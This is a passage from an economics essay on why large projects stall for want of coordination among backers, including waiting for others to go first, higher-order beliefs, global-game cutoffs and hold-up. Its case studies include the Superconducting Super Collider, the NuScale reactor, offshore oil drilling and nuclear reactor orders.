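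Meanwhile, the estimated cost had more than doubled, from $5.3 billion in 1987 to over $11 billion (Rezendes, 1993, *Superconducting Super Collider’s Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). By then, the Department of Energy was confident of getting only $400 million from abroad and expected another $1 billion from Texas. That left the federal government to pay at least $9.6 billion, $4 billion more than the limit set by Congress. If the other countries had paid the full $1.7 billion, the federal share would still have been about $8.3 billion. The shortfall in foreign contributions accounts for roughly a third of the excess, and higher costs account for the rest.

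Each problem could make the other worse, because a year's delay for lack of money would add about $400 million to the cost. But the largest delay in the 1993 estimate came from the administration's own plan to spread federal spending over three more years, which added at least $1.6 billion.

Physics Today reported that for most members of Congress, the $11 billion price was the main reason to cancel the collider. *Looking Back* (1993), an assessment by the American Institute of Physics, also lists the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping and a large class of new representatives. In the key House vote, 81 of the 113 new representatives who voted opposed the collider. Even Sherwood Boehlert, one of the collider's leading opponents, called it good science that the country couldn't afford. So it is far from clear that a single backer who received all the benefits would have finished it at that price.

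The collider's main supporter in the Senate, J. Bennett Johnston, thought that Congress might have found it affordable if Japan and others had helped to pay. The history of CERN's Large Hadron Collider partly supports his view. Before giving final approval in 1996, CERN obtained commitments from nonmembers including Japan, Russia and the United States. The estimated cost later rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, and the partners still finished it. But CERN was also reusing an existing tunnel, and its project didn't face an annual vote in Congress. Rising costs were probably the main reason the American collider was canceled, and firm commitments from partners would probably have improved its chances of surviving them.

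### The NuScale reactor

Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), a group of small public utilities in Utah and nearby states, planned to build the first American power plant made of small modular reactors. These reactors are meant to be cheaper because factories can make much of each unit. NuScale would supply six reactors, totaling 462 megawatts, for a site in Idaho. Each participating utility signed up for a share of the output and the development costs.

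Some towns left early, including Bountiful and Beaver, which withdrew in 2020 over rising costs even though the federal government had just promised nearly $1.4 billion (Deseret News, 2020). In January 2023, the target price of the plant's electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, partly because the old figure was in 2020 dollars and the new one in 2022 dollars. The estimated construction cost had risen 75 percent, from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, according to Schlissel's critical analysis, *Eye-popping new cost estimates released for NuScale small modular reactor* (2023).

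Power Magazine's *Novel UAMPS-NuScale SMR Nuclear Project Gains Participant Approval to Proceed* reported that 26 of the 27 remaining participants voted to continue, and that total subscriptions rose slightly, from 115.9 to 119.9 megawatts. But that was only 26 percent of the plant. Under a revised agreement, UAMPS could end the project and recover its development costs if subscriptions fell short of 80 percent, or about 370 megawatts. The average participant had subscribed to 4.6 megawatts, so UAMPS needed another 54 participants of that size, or a few much larger ones. It didn't find them, and in November 2023 UAMPS and NuScale canceled the project.

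In its official announcement, UAMPS gave the lack of subscribers as the reason. Although this looks like a failed threshold project, the utilities' main fear doesn't seem to have been that too few others would join, since their agreement protected them against that. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Plug Pulled On Carbon Free Power Project* reported that, after the cancellation, participants were to get back all of the $49.8 million covered by their cost-sharing agreement. With such a refund, a backer needs much less confidence that the others will join.

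It gave no protection against cost overruns once construction began. In *UAMPS LINE Commission Presentation* (Baker, 2024), the group's chief executive reports "tremendous interest" from potential subscribers but calls the construction risk of a first-of-a-kind plant an "impassable roadblock". The existing members wanted outsiders to share that risk, but the outsiders didn't want it either. A spokesperson for a nuclear industry group told Utility Dive that the problem was how comfortable customers felt about being first. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, gave a similar explanation, saying customers were right to be wary of untested technology.

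The timing also suggests that the price increase was not the only reason the project lacked buyers. Subscriptions covered only a quarter of the plant before the vote on the new price, so most of the output had no buyers even when the target was still $58. The higher price made the rest harder to sell. In this case, utilities stayed out mostly because of the cost and the risk that it would rise further, and a single large utility with the same information might have refused too. But if the first plant would have taught later builders how to avoid overruns, utilities that had not subscribed would have shared in its value.

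UAMPS has since looked into buying power from a nuclear plant that someone else owns, with an option to buy a stake once the plant is running.

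## When everyone waits for someone else to go first

A project that needs only one backer can also stall, because every possible backer would rather see how someone else's attempt turns out first. Unlike the firms in the previous section, which needed each other's money, each firm here can pay for its own project. A rival's investment gives the firm information but doesn't change what its own project will earn.

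Suppose a firm can build a new kind of plant for 60. If the design works, the plant earns 150, and if not, it earns nothing. The odds are even, so building now gains the firm 15 on average. Suppose also that a government laboratory will announce next year whether the design works. If the firm waits, it will build only after good news, so it has an even chance of gaining 90, or 45 on average. If it counts next year's gains at 90 percent of their value, waiting is worth 40.5, so it should put off the project even though building now is already worthwhile.

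Economists call the extra 25.5 the *option value* of waiting. It exists because the firm can't undo the investment. If it could resell a failed plant for more than 51, it would do better to build right away. The option value also depends on what the firm learns from the laboratory. Without that information, waiting would only shrink the firm's expected gain from 15 to 13.5.

### Two firms and one experiment

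Often the only way to find out whether a design works is for someone to build it. Imagine two firms in the same position, with a design that will work for both or for neither. Each can build this year or next year. A firm that waits will see the result if the other builds this year. If both wait, they will have to build next year knowing no more than they do today.

Building now is worth 15 whatever the other firm does. Waiting is worth 40.5 if the other firm builds and 13.5 if it doesn't. If one firm builds and the other waits, neither gains by switching, but the firm that waits gets much more, and nothing about the situation determines which firm should build.

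If the firms are alike and can't agree on an order, game theorists usually look for a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which both follow the same rule. Here each firm builds now with a probability *q* that makes the other firm indifferent between building and waiting:

15 = 40.5*q* + 13.5(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* = 1/18, or about 6 percent. The chance that both firms wait is therefore (17/18)², or about 89 percent. Real firms don't decide at random, but *q* can also stand for how likely each firm thinks the other is to go first.

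If both firms wait, both then build without having seen a result, and half the time each loses 60. Overall, each firm expects to gain 15, the same as if it could never see the other's result. A single owner of both plants would build one, look at the result and then decide whether to build the other, for an expected gain of 55.5, compared with 30 for the two firms combined. If each plant cost 80, neither firm would go first, because it would expect to lose 5. The single owner would still build one as a test and expect to gain 26.5 from the pair.

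A bigger prize helps little unless it is very large. A successful plant would have to earn 660, eleven times its cost, before a firm would build immediately regardless of what it expected the other firm to do. Delay costs the firm only a tenth of its expected gain, while seeing the other firm's result lets it avoid a 50% chance of losing 60.

### Why more firms may not mean more investment

A firm that waits needs only one of the others to build, so each firm becomes less willing to build as the number of firms grows. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that at least one *other* firm builds stays at 1 in 18, however many firms there are.

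| Number of firms | Chance that a given firm builds in the first year | Chance that any firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 5.6% |

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found something similar in a model where firms see whether others invest, but not how the investments turn out. Firms find opportunities more often when conditions are good, so finding one is mildly encouraging, and seeing others invest is more encouraging. Once there are enough firms, adding more doesn't change the rate of investment, only the number of firms that delay. If they all invested as readily as before, their choices would reveal more about conditions, which would make waiting more attractive.

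Investment can also collapse permanently. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, and that a firm finds an opportunity two-thirds of the time in good times and one-third of the time in bad times. Investing costs 60 and returns 100 in good times and nothing in bad times, so a firm needs to be at least 60 percent sure that times are good before it invests. Finding an opportunity makes it 67 percent sure.

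If there are two such firms, and next year's gains again count at 90 percent, a firm with an opportunity invests immediately with probability two-thirds. A firm that waits and sees the other do nothing is then only 59 percent sure that times are good, so it never invests. When times are good and both firms have opportunities, there is a one-in-nine chance that both wait, take each other's inaction as bad news, and give up.

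Chamley and Gale show that, with very many firms, a period of almost no investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. If the firms are also patient, they hardly ever make a bad investment together, but they may miss a good one. The losses from delay cancel out all they could have gained by watching each other, as in the two-firm example. A longer wait between decisions can prevent a collapse because firms lose more by delaying. In the example of good and bad times, both firms would invest immediately if waiting reduced their gain by 40 percent or more.

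### Waiting to drill for oil

Oil exploration is a good test of these ideas because dry wells are expensive, neighboring areas often have similar geology, and researchers can look up when each company drilled and what it found.

*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. A company that hadn't begun exploring within five years lost its lease. After the first few months, the rate at which companies started drilling on their unexplored leases fell until the end of the third year. It then rose slowly and jumped just before the leases expired. Companies never explored 24 percent of the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of these, nearly twice the cost of a typical well.

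Hendricks and Porter's basic model resembles the two-firm example, but the firms have 20 quarters in which to drill. Using typical revenues and costs, they estimated that each of two neighbors would have about a 5 percent chance of drilling in any given quarter, and that there was a 15 percent chance neither would drill until the last quarter.

The late rush probably wasn't caused by companies holding out for higher prices, which even a lone owner might do before a deadline, because oil and gas prices hardly changed during most of this period. As the years passed, companies' decisions also depended less on what they had bid for a lease and more on what nearby drilling had found. Some evidence suggests that companies delayed less where the leases in an area were unequally divided among them. A company with many leases has more reason to go first because it can use the result of one well to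 decide about its others. Neighbors may also have coordinated in areas with very few leases, where drilling often ended well before the deadline.

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimated what this kind of waiting cost in the North Sea between 1964 and 1990. The British government divided the sea into blocks and licensed them to companies, which could keep their well results confidential for about five years. Hodgson first used the results of all the wells to estimate how much a discovery in one block revealed about the blocks around it. Nearby blocks tended to have similar success rates, but this link disappeared at a distance of about three blocks.

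Companies responded to their rivals' wells, but less strongly than to their own. Hodgson estimated from this difference that they had a 64 percent chance of learning a rival's result before it became public. They could learn it early by trading data or through leaks from shared contractors and employees. Hodgson then built a model in which each company decides every month whether to drill, develop a field or wait. He fitted the model to companies' past decisions and used it to simulate what they would have done under other conditions.

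In one simulation, companies believed that their rivals would never drill again and that no more results would come out, so they had no reason to wait. Exploration happened about 1.5 years earlier, companies developed two-thirds more blocks, and the industry's surplus (company and government revenue, minus costs) was 52 percent higher. The simulation measures the cost of free riding and doesn't describe a policy that anyone could adopt, because the companies' beliefs in it are false.

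In another simulation, companies saw all their rivals' results immediately but otherwise made decisions as before. Surplus rose by 24 percent, mainly because companies drilled fewer wells in poor areas and found the good ones sooner. But companies that expect to see every result have more reason to wait for others to drill. When Hodgson's simulations let companies adjust to this, the present value of the surplus fell by about 12 percent in one and rose by 28 percent in another, where the government published all results immediately. The study is therefore better evidence that waiting was expensive than of how much information the government should release.

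Hodgson also simulated companies that shared all their results and maximized their joint profit, which is close to the test of imagining that the firms merge. Surplus nearly doubled, from $42 billion to $82 billion. Uncertainty about oil prices, which would make even a lone company wait, cost the industry much less than free riding did. Companies could have gained by selling each other more of their data, but they tended to be secretive, partly because secrecy could help them win future licenses. Selling data was also hard because, as Arrow had described, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it.

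### The nuclear stalemate

Whoever builds the first nuclear reactor of a new design bears a *first-of-a-kind cost*, the extra cost and risk of doing everything for the first time. Suppliers have to learn to make the parts, and workers have to learn to assemble them. Later builders avoid much of this cost and also learn what the first plant actually cost, so they have two reasons to wait.

The Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2023) described the American nuclear industry as "stuck in a stalemate". Utilities saw a growing need for nuclear power but were too afraid of cost overruns and abandoned projects to order reactors. The department estimated that a well-managed first plant would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt of capacity and later plants about $3,600.

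Suppose a finished plant is worth $7,000 per kilowatt to a utility and the first one costs $6,200 to build. Going first would gain the utility $800. If it expected others to bring the cost down to $3,600 within five years, waiting would gain it $3,400, worth about $2,000 today if each year of delay reduces the value by 10 percent. The utility should therefore wait, even though the first plant would make money. If a finished plant were worth only $4,500, no utility would go first, though every utility would profit from building later. A single owner of ten such plants would lose $1,700 per kilowatt on the first and gain $900 on each of the other nine.

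The department wanted customers to commit to five to ten reactors of the same design, and Kozeracki, Vlahoplus and colleagues (2024), in *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, proposed spreading the early costs over all of them so that no one would gain by waiting. Vanessa Chan, the department's chief commercialization officer, put the problem this way at a 2024 webinar covered by Utility Dive: "Everyone is in line to be seventh, eighth or ninth". (The section "Contracts and public money that get stalled projects started" covers pooled orders and insurance against cost overruns.)

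But Georgia Power and its partner utilities had already gone first with one large reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, and finished two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) put their cost at about $15,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, before interest, and estimated that the next two AP1000s at one site would cost about $8,300. It attributed $2,900 of the difference to first-of-a-kind costs and $3,800 to inefficiencies specific to Vogtle. For a plant with two AP1000s, the first-of-a-kind costs alone come to about $6.5 billion. The estimate for a plant with four reactors was $7,500 per kilowatt.

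### Reactor orders in late 2026

By late 2026, governments were offering to pay for many of the next steps. In June, the Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts with long manufacturing times for up to ten AP1000 reactors (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* (Walton, 2026) named several utilities that might benefit, but *U.S. Plans to Loan $17.5 Billion to Boost Nuclear Reactor Construction* (Industrial Info Resources) reported that the five projects were still unidentified.

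In October, the US government outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build six AP1000 and two Korean reactors in the United States. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reported that the two governments planned a $10 billion advance payment by the end of the year, mostly for parts that take a long time to make. They had not yet settled the sites, schedules or commercial terms.

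Some smaller and newer designs were further along. TerraPower received a federal construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming. In September, regulators approved a construction permit for a small modular reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, which *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) described as the first for a reactor of this type. X-energy also received a permit for reactors that will supply heat and power to a Dow chemical plant (Canary Media, *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*). This was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's third permit of the year for an advanced reactor, according to its *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

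Some companies were willing to go first, with a lot of government help. The Department of Energy had agreed to pay half the cost of demonstration projects by TerraPower (up to $2 billion) and X-energy (up to $1.2 billion). The law firm Orrick's *Beyond Criticality* (July 2026) found that financing was still difficult, especially for first-of-a-kind plants, and that many announced projects had not reached formal licensing or construction.

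### Are reactors simply too expensive?

Utilities may also have held back because they thought reactors were a bad investment whether they built first or later. If a finished plant is worth only $3,500 per kilowatt and later units cost $3,600, even a single company deciding whether to build all ten plants would build none, so there is no collective action problem.

The Department of Energy's findings partly support this explanation. Many potential customers told the department that cost, or the risk of cost overruns, was their main reason for not committing. It also found that electricity prices often don't reward nuclear plants for supplying steady, low-carbon power. Its 2023 estimates, which included tax credits, put the cost of electricity at $109 per megawatt-hour from an expensive first plant and $66 from later plants. Other sources of steady low-carbon power ranged from $63 to $119.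 Later reactors could therefore compete, but only if their costs fell as much as the department hoped.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. American companies have built reactors to more than 50 different designs, so the country has had little practice repeating one. Vogtle's second new reactor did go through its final stages much faster than the first, with one stage taking 88 days instead of 371. But the same owners and many of the same workers built both reactors, so this doesn't show how much a different utility would save. The speedup also means that a utility ordering several reactors would itself benefit from some of what it learned, which makes going first less of a sacrifice.

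The response of utilities to Vogtle is also hard to explain by waiting alone. Those that wanted to see how the first AP1000s turned out have been able to do so since 2024. The projected cost roughly doubled during construction, from about $15 billion to $32 billion, and a utility that saw this and decided not to build may have decided sensibly. Kozeracki and colleagues argued that Vogtle was a poor guide to the next plant, because construction had begun with an unfinished design and an untrained workforce. But utilities can't be sure of that until someone builds the next plant, so they may now be waiting for the second plant instead of the first.

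Cost is probably the main obstacle, and the advantage of waiting adds to it. The two are hard to tell apart because waiting has the strongest effect on projects that are only slightly worthwhile. In the two-firm example, a firm that expects to gain 15 goes first only 6 percent of the time, and a firm that expects to lose 5 never does. An outsider who saw both firms doing nothing could easily conclude that both thought the plant was too expensive.

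### When firms rush to be first

All of this assumes that the second firm to build can earn as much as the first. Often it can't, because the first firm takes the best customers or the best sites. If this advantage is large enough, firms stop waiting and try to *preempt* their rivals by investing early. The patent races described earlier are one example.

In the two-firm example, suppose that a firm that builds first and succeeds takes some of the follower's 150. If both build in the same year, neither takes anything from the other.

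| Amount the first firm takes from the follower | Chance that each firm builds in the first year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 57 or more | 100% |

A fairly small advantage is therefore enough to get most projects of this kind started. But when both firms are certain to build in the first year, neither learns from the other, and each again expects to gain only 15. The same happens when both wait, except that they build the plants a year later.

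Oil companies drilling in the same sea can have reason both to hurry and to wait. If a reservoir lies under two companies' blocks, each has reason to pump before the other drains it. Hodgson notes that British rules removed this incentive by dividing the profits from shared reservoirs between the companies. The companies still had reason to wait for news about separate reservoirs nearby.

A rush can also do more harm to outsiders. Suppose a failed plant causes an accident that costs them 100. If the design is bad and two firms build at the same time, the damage is 200. If one builds first and the accident happens before the other starts, the damage stops at 100. The section "Whether these problems have slowed AI development" covers whether AI companies have had more reason to wait or to preempt each other.

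## When backers must be confident in one another's confidence

A firm that likes a project still has to judge whether the other backers will pay, and they have to make the same judgment about that firm. So firm A has to consider what firm B thinks of the project, what B thinks A thinks of it, and so on. Economists call beliefs about other people's beliefs *higher-order beliefs*. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two firms that both believe in a project may fail to build it if their belief is not common knowledge.

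### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example, adapted here to the numbers of the two-firm stag hunt. A project costs each firm 30 and is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good project is worth 50 to each firm if both pay. Only firm A learns which it is. If the project is good, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

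If B receives nothing, it is 99 percent sure that the project is worthless, and it doesn't pay. If A knows the project is good but gets no confirmation, either its message or B's reply was lost. A's message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B could reply only if A's message arrived. A is therefore less than 50 percent sure that B knows about the project. It needs to be 60 percent sure that B will pay, so it doesn't pay. If B gets A's message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same doubt about A and doesn't pay either. The same reasoning applies even after the thousandth message. The computers will send about a hundred messages on average, but neither firm will ever pay.

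Few people would follow this reasoning far. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite experiments in which people failed to reason beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs. The result also depends on how the firms communicate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players. If each of the mediator's messages has a 99 percent chance of arriving, a firm that receives one is 99 percent sure that its partner did too, and both can safely pay without confirming anything. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem can persist in larger groups whose members meet publicly and never all at once. One meeting of all the backers may therefore achieve more than many rounds of private assurances.

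### A project with many possible backers

Small differences of opinion about the project itself can also stop firms from investing. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the *global game*, a model of a coordination problem in which each player has slightly different private information about how good the project is. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes a simple way to solve such games when there are many players.

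This example follows a game in Szkup and Trevino's *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*. A project has a strength θ (theta), and it succeeds if the share of firms investing is at least 1 − θ. A project of strength 0.7 needs 30 percent of the firms to invest, while one of strength 0.2 needs 80 percent. Each firm that invests pays *c*, then gets back *b* if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

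If every firm knew θ exactly, there would be two equilibria for any project between 0 and 1, one in which all the firms invest and one in which none do. Suppose instead that each firm has its own estimate of θ, with a small random error. The result then follows in four steps:

1. Each firm invests if its estimate is above some cutoff. A firm whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between investing and staying out.
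2. That firm can't tell whether it is more optimistic or more pessimistic than the others. If there are ten other firms, the number with higher estimates is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to 10. With very many firms, the share with higher estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The firms with higher estimates are the ones that invest. The firm at the cutoff therefore thinks there is a probability of θ that the share investing will reach 1 − θ. For example, it gives a project that needs 30 percent of the firms a 70 percent chance.
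4. On average, investing returns *b* × θ and costs *c*. The firm is indifferent when these are equal, so the cutoff is θ = *c*/*b*.

If *c* is 30 and *b* is 50, the cutoff is 0.6. Every project with a strength between 0 and 0.6 fails, although each firm would gain 20 if they all invested. A project of strength 0.5 needs only half of the firms to invest, but almost none do. The cutoff matches the 60 percent confidence that a firm needs in the two-firm stag hunt, but that game doesn't determine how confident the firm will be.

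The firms can't agree to use a lower cutoff, such as 0.3. A firm with an estimate of 0.3 would see only a 30 percent chance of success, so it would stay out. A firm at 0.31 would then be the least optimistic investor and would see a 31 percent chance, so it would stay out too. Firms keep dropping out in this way up to 0.6. Similarly, firms with estimates above 1 will invest whatever the others do, which encourages those just below them to invest, and so on down to 0.6.

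Firms don't have to work all this out to behave as the theory predicts. Morris and Shin note that a firm will make the same choice if it just assumes that the share of other firms investing is equally likely to be anything from none to all.

### What moves the cutoff

A higher cost raises the cutoff, while a higher return or a refund lowers it. If investors in a failed project get back *r*, the firm at the cutoff is indifferent when θ*b* + (1 − θ)*r* = *c*, so the cutoff becomes (*c* − *r*)/(*b* − *r*).

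| Terms offered to each firm | Weakest project that succeeds |
|---|---|
| Pay 30, get 50 on success | 0.60 |
| Pay 40, get 50 on success | 0.80 |
| Pay 30, get 100 on success | 0.30 |
| Pay 30, get 50 on success or 15 on failure | 0.43 |
| Pay 30, get 50 on success or 30 on failure | 0 |

A half refund therefore rescues projects between 0.43 and 0.6, and in those cases nobody has to pay the refund, because the projects succeed.

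Firms could also tell each other their estimates. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player case in which this can lead to the best outcome, unless a player who stays out still gains from the other's investment. In that case, Aumann's objection to promises in stag hunts also applies to the estimates. So besides tempting firms to free ride, spillovers can make it harder for them to reassure each other.

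### How funding can suddenly collapse

Backers of a long project often provide money in stages or lend it for short periods, so they must repeatedly decide whether to continue. Suppose the terms are again 30 and 50, and the firms' estimates are typically off by about 0.01. If the project's strength is 0.62, 96 percent of the firms invest, far more than the 38 percent the project needs. If its strength slips to 0.58, it needs 42 percent, but only about 1 percent invest. Each firm's opinion of the project has barely changed. Each is responding sensibly to what it expects from the others, though the withdrawal may look like a panic.

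Morris and Shin apply similar reasoning to bank runs, attacks on currencies and loans to risky projects. In their loan example, a lender that pulls out receives the value of its collateral. A lender that stays gets $1 if the project survives and nothing if too many others leave. Better collateral gives each lender more when the project fails, but it also makes leaving more attractive, so the project fails more often. In their numerical illustration, a $1 loan is worth about 50 cents with almost no collateral, but only about 22 cents when the collateral is worth 20 cents. Protection that pays only those who leave can therefore hurt everyone, while a refund for those who stay helps.

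If every firm knew the project's exact strength, a collapse at 0.58 would be a coordination failure in the strict sense, because everyone investing would also be a stable outcome. When firms have only private estimates, that better outcome is no longer stable, so they need better terms or information they can all see.

### News that everyone can see

Suppose an auditor publishes an estimate of the project's strength that is typically off by 0.1, while each firm's private estimate is typically off by 0.05. If the published figure is 0.55, two outcomes are stable. In one, the project needs a true strength above only about 0.01 to succeed, so it almost certainly does. In the other, it needs a true strength above about 0.99, so it almost certainly fails.

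A firm judging the project's strength would give the published figure only a fifth of the weight, since its own estimate is more accurate. But the firm also knows that all the others have read the published figure. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) suggests that this is why public information has a disproportionately large influence. Japan wanted a public signal of this kind from Washington before helping to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider. Open letters can also create common knowledge (see "Why slowing AI development is itself a coordination problem").

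Public information about a project can help or hurt its chances. If firms had only their private estimates, a project of strength 0.5 would fail and one of strength 0.65 would succeed. After a published estimate of 0.55, the weaker project can go ahead, and the stronger one can fail if the firms expect each other to stay out.

In this example, both outcomes are stable when the published estimate is between about 0.41 and 0.70. If firms expect each other to do whatever they did last time, a project that already has funding can keep its backers through repeated bad reports until the estimate falls below 0.41, and then lose nearly all of them at once. They won't return if the estimate recovers to 0.55, because each now expects the others to stay out.

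Only one outcome is stable if private estimates are accurate enough compared with public ones. Szkup and Trevino's condition is that the typical private error must be less than about 2.5 times the *square* of the typical public error. If the public error is 0.1, the private error must be below about 0.025.

Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, showed why this condition may be hard to meet. They added a financial market to a global game. Everyone can see the market price, which combines what many traders know, so better private information also makes this public signal more accurate. Suppose the error in the price is always twice the error in a private estimate. With a private error of 0.2 and a public error of 0.4, there is one stable outcome, but if those errors fall to 0.05 and 0.1, there can be two. They got similar results in a model where people watch one another's actions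 instead of a price. A group planning a reactor may have no market price to follow, but its members can see who has withdrawn.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a global game predicts exactly one outcome, but a weaker objection to the advice about costs and refunds. If the cost in the auditor example falls from 30 to 20, the range with two stable outcomes moves from 0.41–0.70 down to 0.30–0.59. A lower cost still makes it possible to fund weaker projects and harder for stronger ones to collapse.

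### Cutoffs in the laboratory

Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory on groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The students chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. *Y* varied from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In most sessions, it took 10 of the 15 when *Y* was 40 but only 5 when *Y* was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw the exact value of *Y*, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points.

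About 92 percent of the strategies were consistent with a sensible cutoff. The table shows the average value of *Y* above which the risky option succeeded for first-time participants in the sessions with these requirements.

| Safe payment | Best cutoff for the group | Global-game prediction | Result when all saw *Y* | Result with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42–44 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
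| 50 | 50 | 64–66 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

When the safe payment was 20, the students came close to the prediction and missed many chances to earn more. If *Y* was 35, for example, they could all have earned 35 but usually took the safe 20. When the safe payment was 50, they did much better than predicted. The economists suggest that coordination was easier at higher values of *Y* because fewer students had to take the risk. No group settled on a cutoff that required more than 12 of its 15 members.

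These results partly answer the criticism about public information. When everyone in a group saw *Y*, cutoffs varied no more from group to group than they did with private estimates, and were about 2.5 points lower on average. If public information had made several outcomes possible, similar groups that saw *Y* should have ended up with very different cutoffs. The published version of the study, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), likewise found that the outcome was about equally predictable with either kind of information. But the experiment didn't test Angeletos and Werning's mechanism directly, because the students saw a number drawn at random, whereas traders help to set the prices they watch.

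Heinemann and colleagues concluded that regulators should require a firm with several lenders to give every lender the same precise information. They pointed out that a firm with bad results would otherwise have a reason to hide them.

### Better information and more trust

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) studied how the accuracy of private estimates affects cooperation. Their 202 participants, all students at New York University, played 50 rounds in pairs. The risky choice cost 18 tokens and returned θ tokens if it succeeded. For values of θ from 0 to 100, it succeeded only if both students chose it, so a pair did best when both used a cutoff of 18, taking the risk whenever θ was higher.

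| Typical error in each student's estimate | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

Students knew that θ averaged 50, well above the cost, so the theory predicted that those with poor estimates would rely on that average and use lower cutoffs, taking the risk more often. Instead, they were more cautious than predicted, and students with precise estimates were less cautious. With an error of 1, students earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with a predicted 23.6. When students knew θ exactly, more than three-quarters used the best possible cutoff.

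In some sessions, Szkup and Trevino also asked students what they expected their partners to do. Students with precise estimates were too optimistic about their partners' willingness to take the risk, and students with poor estimates were too pessimistic. Their confidence about the project seems to have carried over to their confidence in each other. Playing repeatedly with the same partner probably doesn't explain the good results, because students with precise estimates did about as well in a check where partners changed every round.

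In a related experiment, *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, students could pay for more accurate estimates. When success depended on both partners, pairs who both bought accurate estimates succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for pairs who both chose poor ones. In a version where students stated their cutoffs directly, the success rates were 92 and 62 percent. People who pay for better information may be more willing to cooperate anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment that assigned accuracy.

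Pairs also coordinate more easily than large groups, as the minimum-effort experiments showed. In the groups of 15, removing the uncertainty about *Y* lowered the cutoff by only a few points. A better engineering study might therefore help a joint venture between two companies much more than it would help a project that needs dozens of utilities.

The students' optimism matters because the global-game result depends on what each firm thinks about the others' opinions. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, drop the assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs. They show that outcomes then depend heavily on each player's estimate of the chance that someone else is more optimistic, even when there is almost no uncertainty about the project.

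In the example with a cost of 30 and a return of 50, the firm at the cutoff expects, on average, half of the others to be more optimistic than it is. If it expected two-thirds to be more optimistic, with larger shares proportionally more likely, the cutoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.37. If it expected only one-third, with smaller shares more likely in the same way, the cutoff would rise to 0.77. Widespread enthusiasm can therefore get a project funded without improving the project itself (see "Whether bubbles get risky technologies built").

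## When one investment is useless without another

A power plant in a remote valley earns nothing without a line to carry its electricity, and a line earns nothing without a plant. These are *complementary investments*, which different parties make and which have little value apart. Backers who pay into one fund all contribute money, so a rich backer can make up for a missing one. The owner of a power line can't make up for a missing power plant. (The section "Whether these problems have slowed AI development" covers the chips, power and data centers that AI companies need.)

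*Collective Action Problems and Resource Allocation During Market Formation* used simulations to study how companies build a new market together. The market formed less often when the companies' contributions couldn't replace one another. Differences between companies usually help, because the most eager ones go first and make it safer for others to follow, but in this case they made failure more likely. The study's example is mobile payments, where the technology was ready and customers were interested, but the companies disagreed about what to build and each put off its own part.

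### The danger of committing first

Suppose a toolmaker must spend 40 to develop a machine, and a chipmaker must spend 30 on a factory to use it. Together the machine and the factory bring in 100, for a gain of 30. If the companies agree on a price of 55 for the machine before either spends anything, each gains 15.

If the toolmaker develops the machine first, it has already spent its 40 when the two firms negotiate. The chipmaker can then refuse to pay 55, knowing that nobody else wants the machine. The two bargain over the 70 that remains after the cost of the factory. If they split it equally, the toolmaker gets 35 and loses 5, so a toolmaker that expects this won't develop the machine.

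Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. An informal promise doesn't solve it, because the chipmaker gains 35 by breaking the promise and only 15 by keeping it. A second chipmaker that wanted the machine would protect the toolmaker, because the two chipmakers would bid against each other. A second toolmaker with a similar machine would weaken the first toolmaker's position. The companies could also merge or sign a contract in advance, but it is hard to write a contract for a machine that nobody has designed yet.

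### The big push

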